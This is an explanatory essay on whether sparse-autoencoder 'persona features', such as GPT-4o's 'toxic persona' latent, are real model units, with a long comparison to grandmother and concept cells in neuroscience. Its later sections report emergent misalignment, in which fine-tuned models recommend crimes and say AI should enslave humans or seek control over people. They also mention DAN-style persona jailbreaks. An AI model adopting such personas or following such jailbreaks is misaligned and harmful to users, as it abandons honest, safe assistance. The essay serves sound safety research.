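# Are Persona Features Genuine Units of a Language Model or Artifacts of the Decomposition Method?

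## Persona features, sparse autoencoders and what "genuine" could mean

A persona feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that researchers interpret as standing for a character the model can play, such as a villain, a sarcastic adviser or the usual helpful assistant. The best-known example is a single direction inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, named the "toxic persona". OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that adding more of this direction pushes the model toward malicious answers, while subtracting it pulls a malicious version of the model back toward normal. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the direction by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break GPT-4o's activity into about 2.1 million directions (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

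It is unclear whether that direction comes from the model or from the second network. GPT-4o may contain a unit for toxic characters, which the SAE found. Or its activity may vary in a more tangled way, and the SAE, which has to divide that activity somewhere, happened to make this direction one of the pieces. The difference matters because Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such directions for early warning that training has gone wrong. How well this works depends on how closely the monitored direction matches whatever in the model produces the behaviour.

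### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has one such list, the residual stream, that runs through the whole network. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

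A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. Much of the research on model internals assumes that networks represent meaningful properties as directions, and that the distance along a direction gives the strength of the property. "Feature" ought to mean a property that the model itself represents.

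The obvious candidates for these directions are the neurons, the hidden units of the transformer's MLP layers. An MLP layer applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the axes of its space special and gives some reason to expect features to line up with them. The residual stream, where OpenAI's toxic persona is a direction, has no special axes. One could rotate the whole space, counter-rotate every matrix that touches it, and get exactly the same output. Identifying units there therefore requires a method for choosing directions.

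Researchers first studied individual neurons and found many of them hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an earlier vision model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Most of the field adopted the explanation that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network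 stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. Rarely active features seldom interfere with each other, and a non-linear step can filter out the small false signals. This step matters because, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of nonzero features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of their number. If superposition is right, a neuron that fires for four unrelated things is an axis along which several feature directions have a component. However, *Neural Networks Are Already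 Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argue that neurons are much more interpretable than this account allows.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE looks for the directions that superposition predicts: more of them than there are dimensions, with only a few active on any token. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has two steps. Call the activation vector for one token $x$. The encoder turns it into a long list of values, one for each entry $i$ of the dictionary:

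$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned row of weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Each entry, together with its activation, is a latent. (Many papers call latents "features", which rather assumes the answer to the question.) The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the decoder vectors $d_i$, each scaled by its latent's value, plus a constant $b$:

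$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to keep one number, the loss, as low as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with latent activity and is weighted by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the analyst sets. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the decoder vector, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors, without making the latents any sparser.

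Suppose a model's residual stream has only two dimensions, and its value on some token in a novel is $x = (3, 4.5)$. The dictionary has three entries, which an analyst has labelled based on the texts that activate them: "hostile wording", with decoder vector $(1, 0)$; "fictional dialogue", with $(0, 1)$; and "villain speaking", with $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each decoder vector has length one, and the constant $b$ is zero.

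The encoder row for hostile wording is $(1, -1)$ with no offset, which gives $3 - 4.5 = -1.5$, and ReLU sets that to 0. The row for fictional dialogue is $(-2, 1)$, which gives $-6 + 4.5 = -1.5$, so ReLU sets that to 0 too. The row for the villain is $(0.6, 0.8)$ with an offset of $-0.4$, which gives $1.8 + 3.6 - 0.4 = 5$. Only the villain latent is active. The decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which is 0.5 too low in the second number. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $0.25 + 5 = 5.25$.

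The same token can also be described as 3 of hostile wording and 4.5 of fictional dialogue. This description has zero reconstruction error, but its sparsity penalty is 7.5, so training favours the description that uses the villain entry. If we delete that entry, the third in the dictionary, and keep the other two, the token is described as hostile fictional dialogue, even though the model's two numbers have not changed.

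The loss cannot determine which description is right, because it measures only how accurately and sparsely the dictionary reconstructs the activation. It does not measure whether the model's later layers process villainy as one thing or two. Bricken and colleagues note that their SAE ignores downstream effects, and they consider this an advantage because those effects can be used as a check afterwards. They also kept the encoder simple on purpose, because a more powerful algorithm might recover structure from the activations that the model cannot access.

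A low loss is not evidence of structure either. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) notes that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be "completely structure-less", because it could store a separate entry for every point in the space.

The analyst therefore makes several decisions that the model does not determine, including the type of SAE. Gao and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. Wang and colleagues used TopK with *k* = 64 for GPT-4o. They chose a dictionary size of 2.1 million, the middle layer, and about 136 billion tokens of training text of the kind GPT-4o saw in pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text). They trained the SAE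 on the base model, before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant, and then applied it to the assistant. Templeton and colleagues also used the middle layer, but they kept the penalty, trained on the finished assistant, and made three dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way up GPT-4. The analyst also chooses the seed, the random starting point of the training run, but has no reason to prefer one seed over another.

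### Emergent misalignment, steering and ablation

Persona features drew attention because they offered an explanation for a strange result. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to recommend crimes and assert that AI should enslave humans in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. This effect is called emergent misalignment. According to the persona account, training on insecure code strengthened a bad character the model had already learned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment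 with Persona Features*, report latents that fit this account in four open-weight models, where fine-tuning strengthened jailbreak personas and weakened latents for the assistant's own identity.

Most of the evidence for such accounts comes from interventions such as steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs and observe how the output changes. Wang and colleagues add the latent's decoder vector at every token, using the greatest strength that keeps incoherent answers to 10% or fewer. OpenAI acknowledges that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", with some steered replies rambling or breaking off.

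Ablation, unlike steering, removes something that is already there. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) describes how to ablate a single latent with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$. The experimenter replaces the residual stream $h$ with $h - a\,d$, then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Steering shows what a direction can do at a strength the experimenter picks, while ablation comes closer to showing what the latent was already contributing on that token.

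### Four things "genuine" can mean

Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are in some sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and took no side. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three. The first is any function of the input, which would include "cat plus car". The second is any property that humans understand, but models may well use properties that nobody has thought of. The paper tentatively favors the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though this is hard to check in a smaller network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also leaves open whether true features exist for an SAE to recover.

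"Genuine" is more useful when it names something testable, and there are at least four candidates.

In one sense of "genuine", a persona feature should reappear when the SAE is retrained from another seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count a latent as reappearing if the new dictionary has a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the old one (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Latents often don't reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% were shared across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 entries. They concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses.

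Whether a latent's boundaries come from the model or the dictionary is a separate question. The toxic persona latent may cover war criminals, fictional villains and misogynists because GPT-4o represents them together, or because a dictionary of that size had only one latent for all three. Researchers can test this by changing the dictionary and checking whether the latent survives, splits into narrower ones or loses some of its cases to a neighbouring latent.

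A feature could also be called genuine if the model uses it in ordinary operation, when nobody is adding anything to the model's activations.

The remaining candidate for what "genuine" could mean is a control, which requires that the method not report the feature in a system that lacks it. The usual stand-in for such a system, called the null model, is a transformer with random weights.

A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports on an SAE with 512 latents. Under a new seed, 470 of them (91.8%) had a match, but only 303 (59.2%) had a match in every larger dictionary. So at least 167 latents were repeatable but depended on the size of the dictionary. Latents can also fail to repeat across seeds when the data contains real features. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with known features confined to a few dimensions.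 Their SAEs recovered the right region of the space from every seed, but divided it into different latents each time.

An SAE latent can also match a model's activations closely without having much effect on its output. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares how closely latents match the activations with how much removing them changes the output. A close match raised the chance of a large effect by only 8% over the base rate. One possible reason is that the model carries the same information along a second path, so removing the first has little effect.

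Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used random networks as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and found that latents from these networks often score about as well for readability as latents from trained ones. The random networks' latents were mostly simple, tied to one token or a handful. A latent for a single word could plausibly reappear under every seed without reflecting anything learned in training. This is less of a concern for a latent that depends on who is speaking in a long passage.

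Successful steering does not prove that the model uses a direction as a unit. Suppose the later layers of the two-number model read hostility from the first number and fictional dialogue from the second, and never combine them. Adding three units of the villain vector raises the first number by 1.8 and the second by 2.4. The output fills with hostile dialogue, and any reader would say that a villain had appeared, even though the model does not use the villain direction as a unit.

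## The dispute in neuroscience over cells that respond to one person

Neuroscientists have argued since the late 1960s about whether a single nerve cell can represent a single person. Persona features raise a similar question. In both cases, a researcher finds something in a large network that becomes active for one person or character, and has to decide whether it represents them or only appears to because the researcher tested so few things.

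### Grandmother cells and the "Jennifer Aniston" unit

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, single cells that respond to complex things such as faces, hands and objects. The name "grandmother cell" comes from a story Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT, in which a surgeon erases a patient's concept of "mother" by destroying the several thousand cells that represent it, then turns to the cells for "grandmother". Charles Gross traced this history in 2002 and defined a grandmother cell as one that would "respond only to a specific, complex, and meaningful stimulus", a definition that Roy (2013) quotes in *An extension of the localist representation theory*. The idea allows more than one such cell for each grandmother.

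For a long time, the evidence for cells that respond to one person was poor. Monkeys had cells that responded to faces, but most of these responded to several different faces. Better candidates came from people with epilepsy. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Fine wires picked up signals from cells in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Over 21 sessions, the researchers recorded 993 "units", meaning sets of electrical spikes that look alike. They classed 343 as single cells and the other 650 as multi-units, which can mix spikes from several cells.

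Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The researchers noted which pictures made any unit fire at least five standard deviations above its resting rate. They then ran a second session, usually within hours, with three to eight new pictures of each person, landmark, animal or object that had produced such a response.

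One unit in a patient's left hippocampus fired at all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It produced about five spikes in the 300 milliseconds when it was most active, and almost none at rest. The other 80 pictures, which included famous and unknown faces, animals and buildings, produced little or no response. The unit also did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that in a later experiment the unit did respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

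A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to someone else in the costume. A written name shares no visual features with a face, so the unit must have been responding to something more abstract. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house, so the unit responded according to what the patient believed the picture showed.

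Of the 132 units that responded to anything, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. Neuroscientists now call such cells concept cells. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to call them grandmother cells.

Patients can also activate concept cells by thinking. Roy describes a 2010 experiment by Cerf and colleagues in which a computer used four cells to control a blend of two pictures. By concentrating on one picture, patients made it fully visible in 596 of 864 trials (69%). The cells therefore carry usable information about what a patient has in mind. But the researchers had picked the cells and written the rule for interpreting their activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rest of the brain uses them the same way.

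### The sampling argument

The main argument against grandmother cells is that researchers found these cells too easily. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked through the statistics. Their average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. They took an adult to recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 objects. Suppose each unit responds to exactly one of 10,000 objects. The chance that its object is among the 88 pictures is 88 in 10,000, so the expected number of responding units in a session is

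$$42 \times \frac{88}{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

With 30,000 objects it is 0.12. Researchers would then see one responding unit every three to eight sessions. They actually saw an average of 7.9 per session. The obvious explanation is that each cell responds to many things, nearly all of which nobody showed it. (Some of the gap has a duller cause. The researchers chose pictures that the patients knew well, and familiar people may have more cells.)

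Waydo and colleagues then estimated sparseness, the fraction of all stimuli to which a cell responds. They started by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updated on data from 34 sessions with 1,425 units. The likely range was 0.2% to 1%, with a mean of 0.54%. At that level, each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of the objects a person knows, and a typical picture activates around 5 million of the region's about one billion cells.

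A system with no grandmother cells can easily look as if it has them. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, give the example of a memory model by John Hopfield with 1,000 artificial neurons. The model stores each person as a pattern of 50 active neurons, so each neuron is active for about 5% of the people. An experimenter who showed the model fewer than 10 or 20 people would find many neurons that responded to only one of them.

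Collins and Jin nevertheless defend grandmother cells. They object that Waydo and colleagues assumed the same sparseness for every cell, and the data fit that assumption badly. A sparseness of 0.54% predicts 15.9 responding units per session, twice the number observed, although its prediction for the number of pictures that elicit a response is roughly correct (17.9 predicted, 16.4 observed). One would expect this pattern if a few cells respond to many pictures and most respond to almost none.

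Collins and Jin therefore fitted two populations of cells. About 5% of the cells responded to 4% of pictures, while the other 95% responded to roughly one picture in 4,000. They then allowed for silent cells, which are close enough to an electrode to be detectable but never fire during the experiment. Including these, they calculated that the rarely responding cells could distinguish at least 100,000 categories, enough for one category per cell.

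This calculation misreads the 2005 paper. Collins and Jin took 51 to be the number of units that responded to a single picture in the first session, but it is the number that responded to several pictures of the same thing in the second. Magyar and Collins redid the analysis in *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), using newer data that gave the actual counts, and still found two populations. In the hippocampus, 7% of cells responded to 2.6% of pictures, and 93% responded to about 0.1%.

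These figures also suggest that the cells that respond can be a misleading sample. If researchers tested 1,000 such cells with 97 pictures, about 65 of the 70 broad cells would respond to at least one picture, but only about 86 of the 930 narrow cells would. Broad cells would therefore make up more than 40% of the cells that responded, despite being only 7% of those tested.

The case for one concept per cell did not hold up as well. Magyar and Collins relate sparseness to what a cell codes for with a simple formula:

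$$\text{sparseness} = \frac{\text{concepts active at once} \times \text{concepts per cell}}{\text{total concepts stored}}$$

Correcting for multi-units lowers the sparseness of the narrow cells to about 0.06%. If a person stores a million concepts, the number of concepts each cell represents multiplied by the number one picture activates must be about 600. Either each cell represents hundreds of concepts, or one picture activates many concepts at once, or both. For example, a picture of Aniston could also activate the memory of a television episode she was in, and a cell that stood for that memory would respond to anyone else in the episode too.

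### Bowers and his critics

The arithmetic cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a grandmother cell is. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived the idea in 2009. His definition, as Roy quotes it, is a cell that "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly help to represent anything else. Bowers adds in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the cell may still respond weakly to similar things, and that the brain identifies the thing when the cell's firing passes a threshold. On this view, a cell could be a grandmother cell for Oprah Winfrey even if it also fired a little at Whoopi Goldberg, as one cell did in a 2009 experiment.

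David Plaut and James McClelland, who build models with distributed representations, replied in 2010 that the theory does not specify which things have their own cell. Their example, as Bowers reports it, was a particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. People can perceive that tulip as distinct from others, but there are not enough neurons for every object anyone might perceive to have its own. Bowers answered that the theory covers only things a person can identify. If McClelland cannot tell that tulip from another, a general tulip cell is enough, and the details of the flower come from active cells at all levels of the visual system.

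I think this answers the complaint about numbers.

Collins and Jin strengthen the answer with an estimate of storage. They assume that everything a person remembers about someone takes about 10,000 bits, and that each synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, stores about one bit. A nerve cell has around 10,000 synapses. Each remembered person therefore takes up about one cell's worth of synapses however the memory is encoded, and giving that person a dedicated cell requires little extra storage.

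The complaint about specification is harder to answer. When a cell responds to both Aniston and Kudrow, a defender can say that the familiar thing it responds to is *Friends*. Unless someone names the thing before the experiment, almost any set of related responses can count as responses to one thing.

Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman also replied to Bowers in 2010, arguing that grandmother cells and distributed codes lie on a continuum. They proposed measuring how sparse a code is instead of sorting cells into types. But the measurement depends heavily on what counts as a response. When Waydo and colleagues lowered their response threshold from five standard deviations to three, their mean estimate rose from 0.54% to 1.2%.

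Other measures differ far more. One common alternative, which Magyar and Collins criticise, divides the square of a cell's average firing rate by the average of its squared rates. If a cell fires ten spikes for one picture and one spike for each of 99 others, a threshold of five spikes gives a sparseness of 1%. The alternative gives $1.09^2 / 1.99$, or about 60%, because the weak background firing makes up most of the average. If the background were zero, both measures would give 1%.

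The way patients view the pictures may matter too. In *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*, Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) suspected that repeated viewing makes cells more selective, so they used a single, more natural viewing session. Across 432 cells in the hippocampus and amygdala, the average cell encoded 26% of the objects, nearly fifty times the estimate of Waydo and colleagues for much the same tissue. That gap is far bigger than the one their change of threshold produced. In the hippocampus, 28% of cells encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one.

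### The axis code for faces

A cell can also seem to represent one person when it measures only one dimension along which people differ. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, found such cells in macaque monkeys. They generated 2,000 artificial faces, each defined by 25 numbers for shape and 25 for appearance once shape is removed, and showed them to two monkeys while recording 205 cells in areas of the temporal lobe that specialise in faces.

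Each cell's firing rose steadily along one direction in the 50-dimensional space, called its axis. Changing the face in directions at right angles to that axis did not affect the cell's firing. The researchers could therefore build very different faces that made a given cell fire equally. No single cell's firing identified a face, but using all 205 cells together, the researchers could pick the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time.

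Some of these cells had seemed to represent specific individuals because they responded to only a few people, whichever way the head was turned. An axis code can produce that impression. Suppose faces have two coordinates and a cell's axis is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The cell multiplies the coordinates by these weights and adds the results. If the total exceeds 3, the cell's response equals the excess.

| Face | Coordinates | Position on the axis | Firing |
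|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Ben | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Clara | (3, −1) | 1.8 | 0 |
| David | (−2, 4) | 0.8 | 0 |
| A stranger | (1, 7) | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| A caricature of Anna | (8, 6) | 10.0 | 7.0 |

A researcher who tests only Anna, Ben, Clara and David will conclude that this is an "Anna cell". A second photograph of Anna, at $(4.2, 2.8)$, seems to confirm this because it produces almost the same firing. But a true Anna cell should respond most strongly to Anna and not respond to the stranger. This cell responds equally to Anna and the stranger, who looks nothing like her, because the difference between their faces, $(-3, 4)$, is at right angles to the axis. It also responds more than three times as strongly to the caricature as to Anna.

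In a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) deny that it deciphered the code for recognising individuals. They note that others had long proposed that cells identify faces as a group, and call the grandmother cell a "straw man". According to Bowers, they also point out that a researcher may be able to decode faces from cells that the brain does not use to recognise faces.

### Familiar faces and human recordings

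Bowers instead objected that the monkeys had never seen these faces before, and nobody had proposed that the brain has cells for strangers. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019), in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, argue that the main evidence against grandmother cells comes from studies with this flaw. The right experiment would use faces the animal can identify.

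She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, came close to running this experiment. They showed monkeys 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces mixed with 36 familiar ones, most of which the animals had seen daily for at least a month. For roughly the first tenth of a second, cells responded to both kinds of face along the same axis. After that, the axis for familiar faces diverged from the axis for unfamiliar ones in two of the three areas they recorded from. Familiar faces in the middle of a cell's original axis often produced its strongest responses, which a simple increase or decrease in firing could not explain.

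Bowers was therefore right that results from strangers do not carry over directly to familiar faces. But the new code was another axis code, and it explained responses to familiar faces as well as the original axis did for an equal number of unfamiliar ones. Thirty-six faces are a much weaker test than 1,000, and the study does not rule out rare cells that each respond to one individual. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes monkey face cells that use one axis for faces and a different one for other objects.

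These recordings come from the monkey's visual areas, but concept cells are in the human medial temporal lobe, which may use a different code. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, found an axis code in the human visual cortex and a different code in the medial temporal lobe. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus* describes such a code, based on 3,173 cells, in which each cell responds to objects within one region of a space of visual features. In the example above, a cell that responded to any face within two units of Anna would not respond to the stranger or the caricature, which are each five units away, but it would still respond to Anna's close lookalikes.

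This region code was consistent across four experiments, in which people passively viewed pictures, tried to remember them, or looked around large natural scenes. So the cells' preferences are fairly stable from one task to another, although the study found that the code interacts with the memory context.

A cell's response to Halle Berry's written name is hard to explain if the cell is tuned to a region of visual space. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* that cells in the medial temporal lobe mostly lack sensory detail, and that a full memory combines them with cells elsewhere that supply it. If a patient sees a stranger who looks like someone familiar, a cell tuned to a visual region should respond, but a cell that encodes the familiar person's identity should respond only if the patient mistakes the stranger for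 that person.

### From nerve cells to latents

The worked example applies almost unchanged to SAEs. An SAE's encoder also measures a position along one axis and applies a threshold. The villain latent in the earlier two-number model took the value 5 on a token at $(3, 4.5)$. It takes the same value at $(7, 1.5)$, because $0.6 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.4 = 5$. That second token has a great deal of hostile wording and little fictional dialogue, and might come from a furious product review. A researcher who had tested the latent only on novels would have no reason to doubt the label "villain speaking". (In a TopK SAE the latent must also be among the *k* largest on that token, which can silence it for some of these strangers.)

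The argument over *Friends* also applies to persona latents. If a "toxic persona" latent responds to war criminals, fictional villains and misogynists, an analyst can always find a phrase that covers all three. The label is informative only if analysts can use it to predict which new texts will activate the latent.

Sparseness in the brain is a finding about how cells behave, but in an SAE the analyst imposes it. With 64 active latents per token and a dictionary of 2.1 million, the average latent is active on about 0.003% of tokens, regardless of the model. This is far sparser than the 0.54% that Waydo and colleagues estimated for cells in the medial temporal lobe, but it is not evidence that the model has units for narrow concepts.

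A more basic difference is that a nerve cell exists before anyone analyses it. Even if every claim about the Aniston unit is wrong, tissue still produced those spikes, and the only dispute is over what they represent. Some of the units in these studies depend partly on analysis, since software sorts the spikes and a multi-unit may combine several cells, but rerunning the software does not change the cells. A latent has no equivalent underlying object. The analyst creates it by training the SAE, and training with another seed or dictionary size may not produce it. The closer counterpart of a nerve cell is a neuron in the model's MLP layers, which exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE.

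Models are much easier to study in other respects. The recording sessions with patients lasted about half an hour, doctors chose where the electrodes went, and most nearby cells stayed silent. Magyar and Collins consider a direct test of the concept-cell idea impossible because it would require testing each cell with an enormous number of different things. A researcher with access to a model's weights can record every latent on billions of tokens and look for unrelated texts that activate the latent just as strongly. The researcher can then change one word in such a text and run the model again with everything else held fixed.

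## The case that persona features are units the model learned

An analyst creates a latent by training an SAE, but the latent may match something the model already learned. On the strongest version of this view, predicting text requires a model to learn what kinds of people write it. Fine-tuning then makes some of these characters more active and others less. An SAE trained before the fine-tuning can pick them out, and researchers can directly strengthen or weaken them.

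### Why a model would learn characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present Anthropic's wider theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns during pre-training to simulate a large cast of real people, fictional characters and AI systems. To continue a story in which two colleagues want the same job, for example, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Post-training, the later phase that turns the text predictor into a chat assistant, refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant.

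The theory explains emergent misalignment as a change in the Assistant's character. Training the Assistant on an answer to a request should make it more like the sort of character who would answer that request that way.

Suppose the model starts out treating a careful assistant as 1,000 times more likely than a malicious one. A careful assistant gives insecure code in reply to 1% of ordinary requests, and a malicious one does so in reply to 50%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After one such answer, the odds are still 20 to 1 in favour of the careful assistant. After two, they are 2.5 to 1 in favour of the malicious one. (Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in small steps and does not literally perform this calculation, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the change.)

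If the user had asked for insecure code, a careful assistant would have written it too, so the code would barely change the odds that the assistant is careful. Marks and colleagues support this with experiments in which researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but rewrote the prompts to request it. The model did not become broadly misaligned. This is hard to explain if insecure code simply damages the model, because the code was the same in both cases.

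SAEs trained on a base model usually still work on the finished assistant, so post-training seems to keep much of what the base model represented. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that were active on passages where humans show these traits. Steering with these latents made the assistant show the same traits.

Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may suffer from a "streetlight effect". Representations carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones the model forms later, so researchers may mostly find the earlier ones. The theory also doesn't specify how a model stores a character. A villain could be a single direction or, as work on persona vectors and the "assistant axis" suggests, a position in a small set of shared directions. Evidence for single directions therefore has to come from SAEs.

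### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, a model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

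To find what had changed inside the model, they then ran GPT-4o on 44 open-ended prompts before and after fine-tuning, passed its middle-layer activations through the SAE, and averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens. They ranked the latents by how much this average had risen across nine models trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice. A latent's number is its rank, so the toxic persona latent, #10, had the tenth-largest increase.

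A latent's activation might rise without affecting behaviour, so Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation vector at that layer. They then tested 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75 times that size, on the 40 latents that had produced the most misalignment. They compared these latents at the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment, with the toxic persona latent ranked first.

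The SAE was trained on the base model before the fine-tuning on bad advice, so the fine-tuning cannot have shaped its dictionary. One of the directions in that dictionary still turned out to control misalignment, which favours the view that the model had already learned the feature.

### What latent #10 responds to

In web text, latent #10 is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's three examples are a captured German fighter pilot who laughs about shelling mansions and a crowded market square, a girl in Harry Potter fan fiction who schemes to force Harry to marry her, and a man advertising a four-step system for seducing women. The latent is often most active on words that are not themselves offensive, which suggests that its activity depends on who is speaking over a long passage.

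In chats, #10 is most active on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Many tell the model to play a character without rules, such as "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"). Others use a different trick, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. Wang and colleagues tested whether #10 responds to the character or to any jailbreak attempt. They collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones, and used another model to pick out the jailbreaks that describe a rule-breaking persona. A random persona jailbreak activated #10 more strongly than a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

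This is good evidence for the label, because it predicted which of thousands of new prompts would activate the latent.

Steering GPT-4o with a persona feature produces a character that matches the feature. When asked for its one wish, the steered model responded with a wish for "unlimited control over the lives of all people", in a style that Wang and colleagues compare to that of a comically evil character.

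### Raising, lowering and monitoring #10

Adding latent #10 increases misalignment, and subtracting it reduces misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice. They had screened the latents by adding them to the original model, so subtracting them from other models is a partly independent test.

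They also investigated why training on bad advice would raise this latent. They steered the original GPT-4o with #10 and measured its loss on the training answers, which is lower when the model finds those answers more probable. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Raising #10 is therefore one way for training to make the wrong answers more likely, even if nothing else in the model changes. This fits well with the persona account, in which the model already has a character that would give such answers, and making that character more active is an easy way to fit the data.

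A reinforcement learning experiment also hints that the character existed before this training. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for bad answers. The reward was a single number, so the model had no malicious text to imitate, but it still became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy" persona.

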